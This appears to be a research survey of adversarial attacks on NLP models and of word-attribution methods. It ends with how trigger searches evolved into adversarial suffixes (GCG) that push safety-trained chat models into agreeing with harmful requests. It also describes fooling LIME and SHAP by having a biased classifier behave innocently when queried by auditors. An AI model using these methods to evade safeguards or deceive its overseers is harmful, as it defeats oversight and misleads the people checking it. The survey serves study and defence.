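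A second attack searched for the ten words that would lower a model's score most, whether or not they were grammatical. It cut average F1 across the four models from 75.7 to 6.7, but the strings it produced transferred poorly. Strings built for one BiDAF model cut that model's score to 4.8 and left the other three between 46.4 and 60.5, whereas grammatical sentences chosen for the same model brought all four down to between 32.7 and 37.4. The grammatical sentences exploited a weakness that the models shared, while the ten-word strings mostly exploited quirks of the model they were built for.

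Retraining a model on an attack can raise its score without making it robust to variations of that attack. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on paragraphs with added distractor sentences, its F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, and F1 fell to 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers used in training. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) attributed the failure to the same two cues and used more varied distractors to remove them.

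### Typos and synonyms

Attacks that edit the original text need some rule to protect its meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues relied on readers to understand a word despite a one-letter swap, and allowed a swap only if the result was not in the vocabulary, to avoid turning one real word into another. Their method also covers insertions and deletions, treating each as a series of swaps that shifts the later characters along.

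Their word-level attack found very few usable examples, but some are revealing. In harshly negative film reviews, replacing "good" with "terrific" or "nice" with "wonderful" was enough to change the predicted sentiment. The classifier seems to have given one strong word more weight than the review's overall meaning.

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) achieved much higher success rates by substituting synonyms, with only black-box access to the model. Their genetic algorithm kept a population of altered texts, combined those that came closest to fooling the model, and made further random substitutions. Candidate words had to lie near the original in a vector space adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, and a language model filtered out words that did not fit the context. The model's prediction for one film review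 changed from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive after substitutions such as "horrific" for "terrible" and "youngsters" for "kids".

The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews and 70% of SNLI examples. Each SNLI example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A model must label the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it contradicts the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither.

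TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, starts by finding the words that matter. It deletes each word $w$ from the text $X$ in turn and records how far the model's score for the correct label $Y$ falls:

$$I_w=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If deleting a word changes the label, the importance formula also adds the rise in the new label's score. TextFooler then replaces words in order of importance, keeping the part of speech. It uses a sentence encoder to check each new sentence's similarity to the original. On SNLI, it cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading pretrained language model, from 89.4% to 4.0%.

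The deletion score is an attribution method, and the attack was a test of it. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 59.2% right. On film reviews, it got 68.3% right when the words were chosen at random and 11.5% when they were ranked by deletion score. The score is therefore a good guide to whether replacing a word will cause an error, but a score can pass this test without faithfully describing how the model reached its answer.

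### What readers made of the synonyms

The first human checks were small but encouraging. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label altered reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated how much the original and altered versions differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues called a small difference, though it is close to the middle of the scale. Jin and colleagues used two judges per task and found that the labels for original and altered texts agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs.

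In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected to asking people whether the original and altered sentences were similar, because sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. The researchers instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). For example, TextFooler had changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

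"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" (2020) tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed that the altered text kept its meaning, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rates on five datasets fell from between 85.0% and 95.1% to between 5.3% and 14.8%. Most of the drop came from requiring closer synonyms. Without that requirement, success rates were between 52.9% and 87.1%.

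The looser limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported results were better than the genetic algorithm's. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same limits, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, but needed more than 40 times as many queries.

A larger survey had more mixed results. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people texts from nine word-level attacks. People gave the original sentiment label to 71.86% of the altered texts, compared with 88.78% of unaltered ones. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from that for unaltered text. For BAE and CLARE it was 55.4%, little better than chance. Participants also recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer.

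BAE and CLARE take their replacements from a language model that fills in blanks. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning. For example, "superb" and "dreadful" fit equally well in "The acting was ___." According to *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), attacks that instead use the lexical database WordNet ignore which sense of a word is used in the sentence.

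The two human studies asked different questions, so their results are compatible. The phrase "sappy motorbike" no longer means what the reviewer meant, but a reader may still be able to tell whether the reviewer liked the film. TextFooler therefore exposed real mistakes by sentiment classifiers, but it gives much weaker evidence that models change their answers when the wording changes and the meaning does not. Where the correct label has also changed, a changed prediction is not evidence of a fault.

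### One phrase for every input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short token sequence, which they called a trigger, that would push a model towards a chosen output whatever text followed it. It was the counterpart in language of the universal image perturbations of 2016. Their objective was

$$\min_{t_{adv}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal T}\big[\mathcal L\big(\tilde y,\,f(t_{adv};t)\big)\big]$$

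where $t$ is a text drawn from the dataset $\mathcal T$, the semicolon joins the trigger $t_{adv}$ to it, and $\tilde y$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal L$ is low when the model $f$ gives that output, so the best trigger has the lowest average loss over many texts.

The search starts from a filler such as a repeated "the" and replaces one token at a time. To choose each replacement, Wallace and colleagues adapted the gradient estimate from HotFlip. If the current token has the embedding $e_{adv_i}$, the best replacement is approximately

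$$\arg\min_{e'\in\mathcal V}\;\big(e'-e_{adv_i}\big)^\top\nabla_{e_{adv_i}}\mathcal L$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the set of all the embeddings in the vocabulary and the gradient is an average over a batch of texts. The expression in the middle estimates how much the loss would change if $e'$ took the current token's place. HotFlip looked for the largest increase in the loss on the correct label, while the trigger search looks for the largest decrease in the loss on the target.

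Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. The current token is at (1, 0), the gradient is (0.5, −1), and there are two candidates, at (0, 1) and (2, 0). Moving to the first changes the embedding by (−1, 1), and moving to the second changes it by (1, 0). The estimated changes in loss are

$$(-1)(0.5)+(1)(-1)=-1.5\qquad\qquad(1)(0.5)+(0)(-1)=0.5$$

The search ranks the first candidate higher because it should lower the loss. Since the predicted change in loss is only an estimate, Wallace and colleagues ran the most promising candidates through the model and kept those with the lowest measured loss. Greedy coordinate gradient, the search method used to find the adversarial suffixes of 2023, uses the same kind of estimate.

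Wallace and colleagues cut a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by putting three words in front of each review. They excluded words that express sentiment from their search, since adding "awful" to a review would prove little. The words the search found were unrelated to each other and included an actor's surname. A single word reduced accuracy to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

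SNLI models were even more fragile. Adding one word before the hypothesis cut entailment accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. These figures match the average of three models for the word "championship"; "nobody" lowered the average to 0.23%. The search for these words used the gradients of two of the models, ESIM and a decomposable attention model. The search did not use the third, a version of the attention model built on ELMo, which computes a word's vector from the sentence around it.

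| Correct label | Word added to the hypothesis | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Attention with ELMo, not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Neutral | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

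Across the five best words for entailment, the ELMo model lost slightly more accuracy than the two models used in the search. Because the weakness carried over so completely, it probably comes from something the three models share, such as their training data.

### The trigger as a diagnosis

Suchin Gururangan and others had reported in 2018 that individual words in SNLI hypotheses give away the label. Wallace and colleagues checked whether their triggers were such words, using pointwise mutual information:

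$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

The score is zero if a word appears with a class as often as expected by chance. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of the hypotheses containing a particular word are, the ratio is 2.7 and the score is about 1.

"Nobody" had the highest score of any word for contradiction. "Sleeping" and "cats", which also pushed models towards that answer, were in the top 0.01%. Most of the other triggers ranked nearly as high for their target class, with exceptions such as "adoptive", which was only at the 27th percentile for neutral.

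Wallace and colleagues then tested the reverse by putting words with the highest scores for contradiction in front of hypotheses that followed from their premises. "No" cut the attention model's accuracy to 2.26%, and "tv" cut it to 1.45%. The contradiction scores come from counting words in the dataset, so an attacker could have built these triggers without a gradient or a model. This is about as close as the early text attacks came to a full explanation, because it starts from a cause in the data and correctly predicts which perturbations will work.

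This explanation has two weaknesses. First, "nobody" in front of a sentence can pass for a negation, so some of the changed answers may be defensible, although "tv" can't be read that way. Second, almost any stray word may lower the models' accuracy. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, put "spaghetti", a word they had picked by hand, in front of SNLI hypotheses, and entailment accuracy fell from 91.0% to 19.6%. With words they picked from random samples, it fell further, to 0.6% for "sisters" and 0.2% for "zombie". Bias in the data explains well why some words are so harmful, but perhaps less well why a word chosen without any search lowers accuracy so much.

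Contradiction pairs were more resistant to the triggers, and Wallace and colleagues suspected that another shortcut was the reason. Models tend to answer "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap for every pair. But a careful reader might show some of the same resistance, since adding a stray word seldom removes a contradiction.

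The question-answering attack fixed a false answer in advance and searched for words to put around it. With "new york" as the target answer for every "where" question, BiDAF gave exactly that answer 46.7% of the time, compared with 16.9% when "new york" stood alone in front of the paragraph. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" while keeping the surrounding words raised the rate to 49.2%. So the surrounding words made the model choose the span, almost regardless of what it contained.

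They next cut each question down to its first word. Given only "where?", "who?" or "when?", BiDAF chose the planted answer every time, and given only "why?" it did so 96.0% of the time. It evidently selected a span of the right type and made little use of the rest of the question.

Word counts explained the question-answering triggers less well than the SNLI ones. The "why" trigger contained "because", the word most strongly associated with the text just before answers to "why" questions. But the "who" trigger contained "how", which never occurs in the four words before an answer to a "who" question. When Wallace and colleagues built triggers from strongly associated words, the best one for "where" worked 19.9% of the time, barely better than the answer alone. Some of the tokens that word counts don't explain were probably effective mainly against BiDAF. Removing any token weakened the triggers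 against BiDAF, but shortening the "where" trigger raised its success rate from 30.7% to 51.3% against a model that used ELMo.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, an open text generator from OpenAI. A six-token prefix led the smallest version to write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and a version about three times as large to do so in 58 of 100. The prefix included the name of a racial group, but that name alone had this effect in only 2% of samples. Wallace and colleagues described the prefix as nonsensical and did not trace it to any pattern in the data.

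### Triggers that read like English

They hoped that grammatical triggers would be easier to interpret and harder to notice. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) pursued the second aim in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. A filter can catch nonsense triggers by word frequency alone. The words in the best-known sentiment trigger occur 14 times on average in the training reviews, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. Song, Yu and colleagues therefore searched for inputs that made a text generator produce a working trigger, which kept the trigger close to normal English.

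The new triggers were modestly weaker than the earlier ones. With eight words, they cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%, while the earlier method cut it to 15.51%. On negative reviews, the new triggers cut accuracy to 8.55% and the earlier ones to 2.85%. In direct comparisons, people judged the new triggers more natural 77.78% of the time. When shown altered texts one at a time, people rated 44.27% of those with the new triggers as natural, compared with 22.84% for the earlier triggers and 83.11% for real text. Triggers built for one type of network also cut a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 to 51 percentage points.

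Making triggers read like English did not make the results easier to interpret, because the phrases also had meaning. Song and colleagues barred sentiment words, yet one trigger for positive reviews was about an accident. Their entailment trigger, which mentioned women taking a photograph last month, reduced accuracy to zero. But a hypothesis that followed from its premise may no longer follow once it contains an extra claim, so a model that stops answering "entailment" may be right. Nonsense words raise this doubt less often.

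Arockiaraj and colleagues (2026) kept only triggers with common grammatical patterns and penalised those to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. Accuracy fell as low as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. But they did not exclude sentiment words, and one trigger called the film "disgusting garbage". A person who read those words before a glowing review would also be unsure what the reviewer thought. Just writing "bad" three times cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 37.8%.

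Arockiaraj and colleagues also retrained their classifier repeatedly, generating new triggers after each round. Accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, with no loss on unaltered reviews. They took this as a sign that the original weakness lay in the dataset rather than the model, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because new training data also changes the model. Wallace and colleagues had better grounds for blaming the data in SNLI, because they could identify the words responsible and predict from counts alone that those words would work.

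## Scoring which words matter, and how the scores failed, 2016 to 2020

Word counts can show which words a model learned to associate with a label, but not which words led it to a particular answer. Researchers used attribution scores to identify those words. TextFooler's deletion score was one example, but it only had to find words worth replacing. A score offered as an explanation has to reflect what the model relied on, which is much harder to check.

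### Leaving one word out

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews one at a time and measured how the probability of the correct label changed. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define this leave-one-out score as the probability of the model's original answer with the word minus its probability without the word. TextFooler uses the same subtraction, but for the correct label. A negative score means that the model does better without the word. Li and colleagues found a negative score for "skip" in the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", presumably because the network had learned to treat the word as a sign of a negative review.

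The method assumes that the model can sensibly handle a sentence with a missing word. Two recent methods for language models avoid leaving a gap. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over all the tokens that could have filled the position. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, swap in similar tokens. They compare many sampled outputs because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

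Leave-one-out also assumes that removing a word on its own reveals its contribution, but this can fail even for a simple model. Suppose a model outputs 2 if a review contains "superb" or "moving", and 0 if it contains neither. For a review with both words, the output is 2, and it stays 2 if either word is removed alone. Each word therefore scores 2 − 2 = 0, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. The scores are correct for removing one word, but anyone who read them as importance would conclude that neither word mattered. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a small neural network where the same problem occurs.

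### Gradients at a point and along a path

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model that only adds up weighted pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. For a deep network they used the same straight-line approximation as the fast gradient sign method, with the gradient of the class score $S$ at the image $I_0$ in place of the weights. The saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the largest gradient across its colour channels $k$:

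$$M_{ij}=\max_k\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|_{I_0}$$

The maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4% without training on any locations. The winner, which trained on locations, had an error rate of 29.9%.

In text, multiplying a word's embedding by its gradient estimates the effect of deleting the word, much as HotFlip estimated the effect of a swap. Unlike leave-one-out, this method doesn't need a separate run of the model for every word.

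Gradients fail on the two-word example too. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the two words, from 0 to 1, and let the output be $2\min(1,a+b)$. The output stops rising once $a+b$ reaches 1, so at $a=b=1$ a small change to either word doesn't change the output, and both gradients are zero. This flattening also occurs in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled images up from black and found that an image classifier's score for most of them had levelled off by about a fifth of full strength.

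Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$. They called the result integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If the baseline contains neither word, both strengths rise together along the line, and each gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. Each word therefore scores 1, for a total of 2. The scores always add up to the full change in output, a property called completeness.

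Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no experiment they could think of separated the model's faults from those of the attribution method. One axiom requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores. Another requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output changes, that feature receives a non-zero score. Among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable features alike.

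*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that uniqueness results of this kind depend on assumptions fixed in advance, including which methods are candidates, and that these choices affect the answer. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, while Shapley values split it evenly, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients scores also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, $x_i-x_i'$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black object gets a score of zero even if the network recognised it.

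### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only black-box access. It deletes random sets of words, or greys out random patches of an image, and runs the model $f$ on each altered copy $z$. It then fits a weighted sum $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

with a limit on how many words $g$ may use. Here $z'$ lists which words are present, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The fitted weights are the scores. LIME assumes that a weighted sum describes the model well near the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that sometimes none will.

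The two-word review has four possible copies. If they all have equal weight and the sum includes a constant, the best fit is $g=0.5+a+b$. Both words score 1, but $g$ predicts 2.5 for the full review instead of 2. If the copy without either word has very little weight, both scores fall towards zero, as in leave-one-out. So the scores depend on how closeness to the full review is defined. They also depend on which copies LIME happens to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) covers this among other kinds of uncertainty.

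Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted a rule for setting the weights. They required that the scores add up to the model's output, that absent features score zero, and that a feature's score never fall when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger in every combination. Only Shapley values meet all three requirements:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

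$F$ is the set of all features, and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ have known values. In the example, "superb" raises the output by 2 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added after "moving", so its average contribution is 1. Lundberg and Lee named their scores SHAP and showed that LIME's regression produces them if it uses one particular set of weights. Estimating $f(S)$ requires filling in the missing features. Practical versions usually treat the features as independent when they do this, which can produce combinations that never occur in real data.

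A single number per word also doesn't show how words combine. If the model needed both "superb" and "moving" to output 2, their Shapley values would again be 1 and 1. Leave-one-out does distinguish the two cases, scoring each word 0 when either is enough and 2 when both are needed. Later work scores interactions between words directly.

The best early evidence for LIME came from models whose workings Ribeiro and colleagues already knew. They trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words of any product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often had no effect. They also built a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted this classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 trusted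 it afterward, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

### Confident answers to meaningless fragments

If importance scores are right, removing the lowest-scoring words should leave the ones that matter. Feng and colleagues tested this with input reduction. They removed a low-scoring word, recomputed the scores, and repeated this for as long as the model kept its answer. They tried several orders of removal to find the shortest remaining input. They tested models for SQuAD, SNLI and VQA, a set of questions about images.

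The remnants averaged 2.3 words for SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 for SNLI. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", but the model still selected the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Feng and colleagues then gave people examples that the models had answered correctly.

| Task | People, full input | People, remnant | People, remnant after retraining the model |
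|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 32.37% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.50% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 63.90% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 51.85% |

People's accuracy hardly changed on the neutral pairs, perhaps because "neutral" is a fair answer when the hypothesis has no content. They did worse on the other examples. On most tasks, they also showed little preference between the shortened inputs and inputs cut to the same length by deleting words at random.

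One SQuAD question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave a practice ground for each team. "Broncos" had the lowest gradient score, so it was removed first. A reader could no longer tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence barely changed. The scores were also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from being ranked the most important word to the least important after one supposedly unimportant word was removed.

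Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to give low confidence to an input with no right answer. Bias in the data may contribute. When they gave 150 SNLI remnants to a model with a different design, its label matched the original model's 81.3% of the time, as one would expect if both models had learned the same associations between single words and labels.

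### Attacks on the explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for a perturbation that changes the explanation and leaves the answer alone:

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(I(x),I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\;\;\text{same predicted label}$$

$I$ is the map of importance scores, and $D$ measures how much two maps differ. They attacked gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues that compares activations with those for a reference input. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck without changing the label. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

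Across 512 ImageNet photographs, adding random noise of the same size as the computed attacks left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps did not change substantially, so a viewer would find them less fragile than that figure suggests. The computed attacks disturbed the rankings far more and could shift the whole focus of a map. Attacks also disrupted data attribution, which scores training images by their influence on a prediction. For 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five after an attack.

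A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a weighted sum, $H$ is zero, so the gradient map cannot change. In a piecewise linear network, crossing into a neighbouring region can change the map a great deal while the score barely changes.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, altered the model instead of the input. They imagined a company that wants a regulator to approve a biased classifier $f$. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial records, which a second classifier can learn to recognise. The company can therefore deploy

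$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if }x\text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\psi$ uses only a harmless feature. In their tests $f$ used nothing but race or gender. The table shows how often the explanation moved away from that feature, and how often the disguised classifier still agreed with $f$ on real records.

| Dataset | Feature $f$ used | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement with $f$, LIME version | Agreement with $f$, SHAP version |
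|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending risk) | Race | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

In one COMPAS case, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight for a meaningless feature went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to deceive. When $\psi$ used two harmless features, the sensitive feature dropped from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a regulator who used both would be harder to deceive. Researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

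### Odd models or bad explanations

Feng and colleagues defended the scoring methods in the Broncos case on the grounds that the model did not use the word, so the low score was correct and the fault lay in the model. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) likewise argued that new interpretation methods would not be enough without better models. Ghorbani and colleagues made a similar point about their own attack. Gradient saliency measures a network's sensitivity at one exact image, so the maps for the original and altered images can both be correct if that sensitivity changes sharply between them.

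In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify the assumption this reply rejects: that a model that gives similar answers to similar inputs must also reason about them similarly. Without that assumption, changing a map without changing the answer does not discredit the map. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. By that standard, the meaningless remnants show that the models behave strangely, but not that the scores were wrong.

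This defence doesn't cover every failure. When either of two words is enough for a model's prediction, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, though nothing is odd about the model. Slack and colleagues made the model in their experiment odd on purpose, but LIME's error came from testing it on artificial records, when the regulator wanted to know how it behaved on real ones.

One way to separate the two kinds of fault is to keep the scoring method and change the model. Feng and colleagues retrained their models to be unsure about remnants while still answering ordinary inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within a percentage point of its earlier level. The remnant "did" became "spend Astor money on ?", the average SQuAD remnant grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and people understood more of the remnants. Retraining on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect, so at least part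 of the fault lay in the original models. But the retrained models had been trained on the same kind of fragment that the test produces, and people still scored far lower on the new SQuAD remnants than on full questions.

The opposite approach is to keep a model whose workings are known and change the scoring method, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their ten-word classifiers. Any error in the scores then comes from the method. But such models are much simpler than the deep networks people want explained, and a method that works on them may fail on those networks.

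A more direct test of Ghorbani and colleagues' maps would be to slightly change the high-scoring pixels in both the original and the altered image. If each map predicts the effect on its own image, the network's sensitivity has changed and the maps are right. The changes would have to be small because, as Sundararajan and colleagues warn, heavily altered pixels can lower the network's prediction score by making the image unlike anything in training. The test would therefore show whether a map is right about small changes, but not what the network would do if an object were missing.

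Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will prove faithful everywhere, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or range of inputs. LIME might then be good enough for a simple classifier of reviews, but not for a model whose owner has a reason to mislead the person checking it.

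## From triggers to adversarial suffixes, 2020 to 2026

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues to find words that made a model's answers correct instead of wrong, as a way to study the knowledge in pretrained language models. BERT and its successor RoBERTa are trained to fill in blanks, so each prompt was a film review followed by a few trigger tokens and a blank. Shin and colleagues scored each label by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to words linked to it, such as "marvelous" for a positive review. They then searched for trigger tokens that made the correct label likely across many reviews.

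For RoBERTa, the search selected "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With these words after each review, and no change to its weights, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test sentences correctly. Shin and colleagues' handwritten prompt, "this movie was" followed by the blank, gave 85.2%. The gap was wider for BERT, which scored 82.3% with a trigger and 63.2% with the handwritten prompt. The trigger was the same for every review, so the models must already have held most of the information about sentiment, but it is not clear from the scores why this phrase elicited it better than plain English.

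AutoPrompt uses a search method much like that of Wallace and colleagues. It picks one position, uses gradients to shortlist replacements, runs them through the model, and keeps the one that does best.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoided swaps altogether. Their method, GBDA, gives each position $i$ a set of probabilities $\pi_i$ over the whole vocabulary and feeds the model a weighted average of the embeddings:

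$$e(\pi_i)=\sum_j(\pi_i)_j\,e(j)$$

If two tokens have the embeddings (0, 1) and (2, 0) and equal probability, the model receives (1, 0.5), which is not the embedding of any token. Because probabilities can change in small steps, ordinary gradient descent works on them. A randomised sampling step keeps each mixture close to a single token, and the attacker then draws real text from the final probabilities. Guo and colleagues also penalised text that was unlikely or that drifted from the original meaning. GBDA cut BERT's accuracy at sorting news items from 95.1% to 2.5%.

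Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, searched for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together:

$$\max_{x,\,o}\;\phi(x,o)+\lambda\log p(o\mid x)$$

Here $\phi$ scores how well the pair shows some behaviour, and the second term, with weight $\lambda$, favours outputs that the model would produce. Jones and colleagues presented this as auditing, in which a developer describes a fault and searches for examples before release. When $\phi$ rewarded pairing a French prompt with an English output, they found that GPT-2 continued the garbled French "faire affluent lieu versdu" with "is of the poor". Their algorithm, ARCA, also changes one token at a time, but it averages gradients at several random tokens, because the gradient at the current token alone poorly predicts the effect of substituting a token far from it.

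### Weak attacks or robust models?

By 2023, developers were training chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ARCA and GBDA could make such models produce a chosen toxic word. The attacker could write only in the user's part of the conversation, and the chat software added tokens after it that the attacker could not change. With the attack placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on a LLaMA chat model without safety training. On Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

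Either the safety training worked or the attacks were poor at finding inputs that existed. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems with known answers, much as Ribeiro and colleagues had tested LIME on classifiers they already understood. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token, then ran ARCA and GBDA on the same problems. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

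The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore no evidence that it was robust. Carlini and colleagues had easily controlled similar models through altered images, and they conjectured that a better text search would succeed too.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Within weeks, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had such a search. Carlini and Nasr were among them. They left the user's request as it was, added a suffix, and searched for suffix tokens that made the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. For a harmless request, the target might be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". If the target's tokens are $t_1,\dots,t_H$ and $x$ is the whole prompt, the loss is

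$$\mathcal L(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Suppose the target has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the whole target is 0.36, and the loss is 1.02. If a new suffix raises the first token's probability to 0.7, the target's probability rises to 0.504 and the loss falls to 0.69.

The search targets only the opening of the reply because a chat model generates each token based on what it has already written, and a reply that starts with agreement tends to continue that way. The opening also repeats the request, because otherwise a suffix could make "Sure" likely just by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

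In each round of the search, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the algorithm uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for every position in the suffix. It then draws a random sample of these swaps and runs each altered prompt through the model to compute its exact loss. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts the next round from the updated suffix.

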